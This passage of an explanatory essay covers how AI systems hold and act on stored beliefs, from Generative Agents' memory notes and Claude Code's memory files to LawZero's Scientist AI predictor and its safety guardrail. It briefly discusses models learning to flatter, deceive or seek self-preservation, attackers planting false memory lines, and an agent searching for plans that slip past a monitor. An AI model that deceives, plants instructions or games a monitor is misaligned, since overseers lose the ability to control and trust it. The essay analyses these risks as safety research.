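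With lookups on, the deleted answer came back in 0.7% of cases for the database that Zhao and colleagues released. The figure reached 13.6% in databases that Raeesi and Roed built to contain other entries that could lead to the same answer. For example, someone might delete the entry that gives Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States but leave one that gives it as the "seat of government". The program searches for the closest entry, so it can return the remaining one.

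The model answered only about a third of the questions about those databases exactly right before the deletion, so the 13.6% it answered correctly afterwards was still about two fifths of its earlier accuracy. As with Nina's padded chair, one support remains after the other has gone. A truth maintenance program would have recorded both supports, whereas an administrator here has to search the database for other entries that lead to the same answer, but can at least read them.

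### A search that people cannot read

A later version of the design, *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), searches more effectively, but people can't read its queries. The program searches with a list of numbers, the model's internal activity at the point of the lookup, instead of a written query such as "Napoleon, Birth Date". It then finds the entry whose own list is most similar. The entries are still readable text linked to their source documents, so a person can see what the search returned.

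On SimpleQA, a test of deliberately difficult factual questions, a version with 360 million weights scored 21.7%, while an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 1.3%. The small model's score was also higher than the one on the test's public leaderboard for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model from 2025. With the database switched off, it correctly answered 9.2% of a set of general-knowledge questions, about half of the ordinary model's 18.6%, so training had kept much of the knowledge out of the weights, but not all of it.

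Feldman and colleagues also examined the model's mistakes on questions about lesser-known subjects. Most came from fetching the wrong entry, fewer from not looking anything up, and very few from misusing a fetched entry. A model trained to copy what it looks up therefore nearly always uses it. Forcing the model to do a lookup before answering raised scores by up to 9.3 points. The learned part of the system fails mainly at finding the relevant fact among millions, which Bar-Hillel doubted any program could do for every problem.

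### Generative Agents: notes that change a plan

A language agent's store usually holds what has happened to it, alongside or instead of general facts. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, filled a simulated town called Smallville with 25 characters, each controlled by a language model. For each character, a program kept a list of dated notes in English, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries". The list soon became too long for a prompt, so the program scored every note and passed on only the best:

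score = recency + importance + relevance

The recency score falls by half a per cent for every hour of game time since the program last fetched the note. Importance is the language model's rating of the event from 1 to 10. For example, cleaning a room gets a 2 and asking someone out gets an 8. Relevance measures how close the note's meaning is to the current situation. The program rescales each score to between 0 and 1, then adds the three together.

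In one scene, John comes home and sees his son Eddy walking in the garden. The scores below are invented to show how the choice works.

| Note in John's memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eddy is working on a music composition for his class. | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Eddy likes to walk in the garden when thinking about music. | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| John brushed his teeth. | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

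The program gave the model a prompt containing a summary of the notes about Eddy and a question about whether John should react. The model's output was that he could ask about the composition. The program then had the model rewrite John's plan from that moment on, and John asked Eddy how the project was going. A belief-desire-intention agent also changes its plans when its beliefs change, but only in ways that a programmer has provided for, whereas nobody had written a plan for John to follow when he met his son in the garden.

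The model also wrote more general notes, called reflections, and cited other notes as evidence for them. For example, it cited four notes as evidence that a student called Klaus was dedicated to his research. Doyle's truth maintenance program also stored reasons for its beliefs, but those reasons determined what the program believed. A language model produces both the reflection and the list of evidence, so the list may be incomplete or include notes that made no difference.

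Park and colleagues tested whether the notes mattered by interviewing the characters with and without access to them, and 100 people ranked the answers by how believable they were. The complete system ranked first. Removing the reflections lowered its rating, removing the plans as well lowered it further, and a version with no notes ranked last. One character, Abigail, could describe her acquaintance Rajiv with her notes but denied knowing him without them. This is good evidence that the notes as a whole cause the characters' behaviour.

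Individual notes had less predictable effects. A character called Tom had heard about a Valentine's Day party and had agreed to discuss the local election there. When asked about the party, he wasn't sure there was one, but he remembered what he had to discuss at it. The program had fetched the note about the discussion without the note about the party. Another character, Yuriko, described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. The model had learned about the eighteenth-century economist of that name during training, and it used this knowledge from its weights in an answer that was supposed to come from Yuriko's experience.

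### Memory files in a coding agent

Agents in everyday use also keep written notes. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that each session with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, starts without the earlier conversations. Two sets of text files carry information between sessions.

| | Files that people write | Notes that Claude writes |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Instructions and rules, such as coding standards | What it has learned, such as build commands and the user's preferences |
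| Where they apply | A project, a user or an organization | One working copy of a project |
| What the program loads | The files, in every session | The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, in every session |

Anthropic recommends adding a line to the first set when Claude makes the same mistake twice. According to FreeAcademy's course *Memory and Auto-Memory*, users can also read and edit the notes Claude has written. One sample note gives a faster command than the usual one for building an application.

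People can therefore find and correct these beliefs about as easily as Prolog facts, but the notes lack the review that Cycorp's staff gave each statement in Cyc. If the build command changes and nobody updates the note, the program will keep loading the old one. It would also load a line that an attacker had planted, and a false line in an organization's shared file could affect many people's sessions. People can read a correction on line 250 of Claude's notes, but because of the size limit, the program doesn't load it at the start of a session, so it may have no more effect than a comment in a Prolog program.

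A false note is likely to affect the model's behavior if the model reads it. When Slocum and colleagues put false claims in prompts, the claims carried over to related tasks, though the model often gave them up when challenged. A user who suspects a note is false may therefore get the agent to drop it in one conversation, but has to edit the file to keep it out of the next.

### Whether the notes count as beliefs

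In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents like the characters in Smallville have beliefs, according to most of the leading philosophical theories of belief. They propose that an agent believes something when a sentence expressing it is in the agent's memory, and they test this proposal against one theory after another. Their argument is a step towards asking whether things can go well or badly for such agents.

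| Theory | What a belief requires | Do language agents have beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | A tendency to act, and to form other mental states, as if the proposition were true | Yes |
| Interpretationism, including Dennett's view | Behaviour that makes sense in light of the belief | Yes |
| Representationalism | An internal state that is true or false and has the right effects | Yes |
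| Wide dispositionalism | The same tendencies, plus tendencies to have certain conscious experiences | Borderline cases at most, if they are not conscious |
| Psychofunctionalism | The role that beliefs have in the scientific account of human thinking | Possibly not |

Representationalism matters most to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument because it sets strict requirements for a believer's internal states and probably has the most supporters. They use the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version, which requires states that can be true or false, have effects, and mostly fit everyday generalizations about belief and desire. A sentence in a character's memory is true or false, and its presence helps determine what the character does. Isabella's notes included the aim of holding a Valentine's Day party, and she invited people around town. Fodor thought that people reason in an inner language of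 thought. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents have one too, and that it is English.

This proposal largely answers Ramsey and colleagues, who could find no separate beliefs in Network A. The notes are separate and readable, and a person can delete one without changing the others. The proposal fits Tom and Yuriko less well. Tom's memory contained the note about the party, so on this proposal he believed there would be one, but he answered as if he were unsure. A defender can reply that people also forget things they know. Yuriko acted on information that was in none of her notes, which suggests that an agent's notes are at most some of its beliefs.

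The philosopher Bradley objects that an agent's behaviour can't show that it has beliefs. According to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, Bradley imagines replacing the language model inside an agent with a "Blockhead", a device that gives exactly the same outputs but intuitively has no beliefs or desires. The agent would behave as before, so anyone who claims that the original agent has beliefs must explain what happens inside the model. The example also challenges the representationalist argument, because the notes would still be in the agent's memory and changing one would still change what the agent did. A defender of that argument must therefore either accept that an agent with a Blockhead inside has beliefs or require something more of whatever reads the notes.

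Bradley's other objection is to the Reality Requirement, a condition that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use to avoid crediting fictional characters with minds. Bradley argues that the requirement either is false or risks excluding language agents too. The characters in Smallville are an awkward case because they live in a simulated town and the language model is in effect writing their parts.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether the language model itself has a mind into whether it has internal representations and whether it has dispositions to act. An agent's notes are readable representations stored outside the model. An engineer most needs to know how the model will act on those notes, and can't determine this from the notes alone.

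### What the model does with a stored sentence

An AgentSpeak agent that believes `jammed(v1)` will not use its plan to close v1, because the interpreter checks the plan's condition first. An engineer can confirm this by reading the plan, and a model checker can prove it for every input on a list. A language agent with the note "Valve v1 is jammed" would probably avoid v1 too and choose v2. But its choice comes from billions of weights, and no code requires it to take the note into account.

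Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found that how much a sentence affects a model depends on things an inference engine would ignore, such as whether a claim comes from an encyclopedia or an anonymous post. It also depends on training. Qwen3-8B seldom treated false facts in its prompt as its own knowledge until Sutradhar and Roger trained it to. The limited memory models are a favourable case because they were trained throughout to copy what they looked up.

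This sensitivity is sometimes useful. A model that ignores an absurd or suspicious note may avoid a mistake that MYCIN or STRIPS would have made, since they had no way to doubt a stored statement that nothing contradicted. But the model can also ignore a true note that conflicts with what it learned in training. An engineer can't tell which will happen by reading the file.

An engineer could ask the agent why it acted, but its answer is not tied to its behaviour as MYCIN's was. A language model writes its explanation, and any reasoning before the answer, with the same weights that produce the rest of its text. Sutradhar and Roger deliberately trained Qwen3-8B to act on the false facts without mentioning the prompt as their source, and it usually did so. Because of that training, their result does not show how often ordinary models leave out their sources, but it does show that a stored sentence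 can determine an answer without appearing in the explanation.

Keeping the sentences outside the weights allows a better test, because an engineer can delete a note, run the agent again on the same task and compare the results, as Raeesi and Roed did with database entries. The program can also log which notes it gave the model, so the engineer knows which ones could have had an effect. The result is still uncertain if another note or the weights supply the same information, and a model's output can vary between runs even when nothing has changed.

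Anthropic says that Claude treats its memory files "as context, not enforced configuration", and that Claude follows short, specific instructions more consistently. For an action that must never happen, Anthropic tells users to write a hook instead, which is a check that runs before the action and can block it whatever Claude decides.

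## Scientist AI: a proposal to learn beliefs in the form of explicit statements

A language agent's notes are readable, but how it uses them depends on a network trained to continue text. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead training a network to judge how probable it is that a statement is true. The design, called Scientist AI, is meant to explain and predict events without having goals of its own. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build it.

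The design responds to a worry about how developers train language models. A model that imitates human writing may pick up human aims, such as staying alive, and further training that rewards answers people like may teach it to flatter or deceive. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that nobody asked for.

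### Theories and probabilities

In the 2025 design, a world model produces theories that could account for the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate how probable an answer is. Both work with statements in ordinary or formal language. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which Bengio and others published in 2026, divides the work in a similar way. An Explainer proposes statements that may bear on a question, and a Predictor, Q, gives probabilities. Training should bring the Predictor close to this target:

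Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

Here y is the statement in question, x is anything the user asks the system to suppose, and D is the training data. P is the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with a very wide range of theories, favouring short ones, and giving more weight to those that account better for D. Nobody can calculate P exactly for most interesting questions, so a neural network approximates it.

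Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient's kidneys will fail. The Predictor can answer in a single pass, or the Explainer can first propose a relevant statement, such as "this medicine damages the kidneys". If the Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.3, and puts the risk of kidney failure at 0.5 if the statement is true and 0.1 if it is false, the predicted risk is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22. The system can show the doctor the statement along with the answer.

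The Predictor holds its knowledge in its weights rather than in a knowledge base, and expresses it as a statement with a probability only when someone asks. A user can supply a correction as x, but it affects only that query. A lasting change requires new data and more training.

### "Someone wrote that X" and "X is true"

Most text records what people said, which may be false. Before training, a program would therefore treat direct measurements, the results of computations and proven theorems as facts, and turn everything else into a record that a certain source said something at a certain time. The Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward would enter the data only as a record that the society's website said so in 2025.

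Sorting alone would teach the Predictor only who says what. The design therefore adds a training rule that whenever a record has the form "A wrote that X", the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. The Predictor gives this statement a probability, and training adjusts the weights according to how well the explanation accounts for the records. A single fact about a chemical compound could account for measurements, papers and translations that would otherwise each need a separate explanation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* assumes that training will favour such facts for this reason.

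Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 invented documents to implant in a language model the claim that cakes bake best at 450°F. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the Predictor initially gives this claim a probability of 10% and then receives the records in the table.

| Record | Probability of this record if the claim is true | If the claim is false | Probability of the claim afterwards |
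|---|---|---|---|
| An oven manufacturer makes the claim in an advertisement. | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11% |
| 40,000 articles repeat the advertisement. | The same in both cases | The same in both cases | 11% |
| A test cake baked at 450°F burns outside and stays raw inside. | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.5% |

Each record multiplies the odds of the claim by the ratio of the two probabilities. The advertisement raises the odds only from 1:9 to 1:8, because the manufacturer would say much the same thing if the claim were false. The articles leave the odds unchanged, because their writers would have copied the advertisement whether or not the claim was true. The test cake divides the odds by eight, to 1:64. The separate statement "the manufacturer made this claim" stays close to certain throughout. A language model trained to predict the same articles would learn to write "450", because they contain it.

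A real Predictor would have to learn the numbers in the middle columns and that the articles had a common origin. If it treated each article as independent evidence as strong as the advertisement, twenty articles would raise the probability from 11% to 57%. This is the independence problem that Heckerman found in MYCIN's certainty factors.

Another gap is that the 2026 paper lists what the sorting program must do but gives no finished method for doing it. The paper also proposes tests of whether a trained Predictor maintains the distinction. One test compares its answers to "X is true" and "A said that X", then checks whether the answers change when the claim is reworded or translated.

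### Using probabilities to block an action

People could ask such a system about any claim they can put into words, including the likely effects of an action, and it would answer with a probability that shows how uncertain it is. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor gives a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. This number has a clearer meaning than a certainty factor in MYCIN because, if the Predictor is well calibrated, about one in twenty of the statements it rates at 0.05 will be true.

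The same probabilities can serve as a safety check, which LawZero calls a guardrail. People first specify a harmful event, H. Before the system releases an answer, separate code asks the Predictor how likely H is if the answer goes out and how likely it is otherwise. It withholds the answer if

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α

where α is a threshold that people choose. LawZero imagines a user asking whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55%, and the chance that revealing this figure would lead to harm at 30%. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. The logarithm of 42 is about 3.7, so any threshold below that would block the answer.

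Because the rule compares odds, it is less sensitive when harm is already likely. An answer that raised the probability of harm from 50% to 60% would score only 0.4, despite adding ten percentage points of risk. Many answers that each pass the check could also add up to serious harm, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* has to assume separately that they do not. The rule also depends on withholding an answer being the safe choice, which it may not be in a medical emergency.

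To check another AI system, the code would query the Predictor about a proposed action instead of an answer. A hook in Claude Code can apply a fixed rule, such as never deleting a certain folder. The Predictor could in principle evaluate an action that nobody had foreseen, but the decision would then depend on a learned estimate.

### LawZero's progress up to late 2026

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. In July 2026 it had roughly 40 staff and had not decided what it would eventually sell, according to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026). That month the chip company Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said it would use to train and evaluate core components at scale. In September, LawZero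 (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany, equivalent to US$216 million according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

The publications are mostly theoretical. They include the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview and the 2026 safety argument, which is mathematical and contains no experiments. LawZero also lists an experiment, but it tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights, not the Scientist AI design. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity during one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances is a technique that developers use in training, so the result is relevant to whether a model could detect that it is being trained.

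### Whether the stated beliefs produce the answer

MYCIN printed the same rules that it ran. Scientist AI would do this only in part. In the kidney example, the 0.3 for "this medicine damages the kidneys" is used to calculate the answer, so the explanation shows part of the calculation. But all three numbers come from weights that people cannot read, and a single-pass answer uses no intermediate statements.

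The network might also have a hidden tendency to favour a certain answer and give the intermediate statements whatever probabilities lead to it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that these probabilities would be inconsistent with others the Predictor gives, and that training penalizes inconsistency. This would make a false explanation hard to sustain, though not impossible. The paper acknowledges that the network could hold beliefs that never appear in the Explainer's statements. An engineer could look for signs of this by comparing single-pass answers with averaged ones, since a large gap would mean that the stated reasons do not account for at least one of them.

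### What the statements can express

Statements in human language may not capture everything a network has learned, such as what a cat looks like. LawZero's researchers answer that people can combine familiar words to describe new things, and their system can also use mathematics and code. This lets the system state more, but a long program describing what cats look like would not be much easier to inspect than the network's weights.

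The words might also represent something different in the network from what its users take them to mean, a problem McDermott warned about with suggestive names. The 2026 paper predicts that the data will prevent this, because a misread statement would fit badly with its paraphrases, translations, contradictions and related measurements. This is plausible for statements about cakes and kidneys, but less convincing for statements about another AI system's intentions, which nobody can measure directly and which a safety check might need to assess.

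Friedl and colleagues think the impossibility theorem covers Scientist AI. If it does, feedback on the Predictor's answers alone cannot guarantee that "X is true" will come to mean that X is true, rather than that people who checked X would accept it. The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so it is compatible with LawZero's paper, which claims only that a dangerous Predictor is improbable under certain assumptions. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers.

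### Whether a predictor could acquire goals

LawZero argues that rewarding a system for accurate forecasts could teach it to steer events, just as a Brazilian footballer could predict that Brazil will lose a World Cup match and then play badly to make the prediction correct. It proposes training the Predictor only on a fixed set of past records and never rewarding it for what happens after it answers. Under this proposal, developers also must not choose between versions of the Predictor by how accurate their forecasts proved after release, but they can add those outcomes to the data for a later training run, as ordinary records.

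Some forecasts change what they predict, even if the system making them isn't rewarded for influencing the outcome. If a bank's customers would panic at a published 90% chance of failure but stay calm at 5%, both forecasts could be accurate once published, and choosing between them helps determine whether the bank fails. The design gives this choice to separate code with written criteria, such as preferring the forecast that makes harm less likely, so engineers can at least read how the system chooses.

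Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The main theorem of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* limits the probability of this:

Pr(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The theorem compares Predictors whose answers are about equally far from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any such group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

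The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. For instance, a chatbot might have to get 100 harmful messages past the check for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. The paper offers this only as a rough illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a network's errors often share a cause. A Predictor that had not learned to recognize slow manipulation could make all 10,000 errors for that one reason. If the data contained too little about manipulation for the ideal reasoner to recognize the danger either, the Predictor would not count as dangerous under the theorem.

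Nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could disprove a low estimate of R by finding many dangerous Predictors in one group, but finding none would not confirm the estimate.

### Agents that other companies build

Companies already sell agents that write code or book flights, and a system without goals does not replace them. LawZero therefore aims to check those agents instead of competing with them. Patriquin reports that its immediate aim is a tool that attaches to existing models, and Be Giant names Claude and Gemini as examples of systems the tool would monitor. According to The Korea Times, Bengio also wants international institutions and treaties, and told the news agency AFP that every company must comply with future restrictions.

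The check would protect people only where a company installed it and let it overrule the agent. Checking an agent's plans would also be harder than answering an ordinary user's questions, because a capable agent might try plan after plan until it found one whose harm the Predictor underestimated. The 2026 paper leaves deliberately misleading queries and the safety of agents built around the Predictor to later work, so its theorem does not yet cover the first use LawZero has planned for the system.
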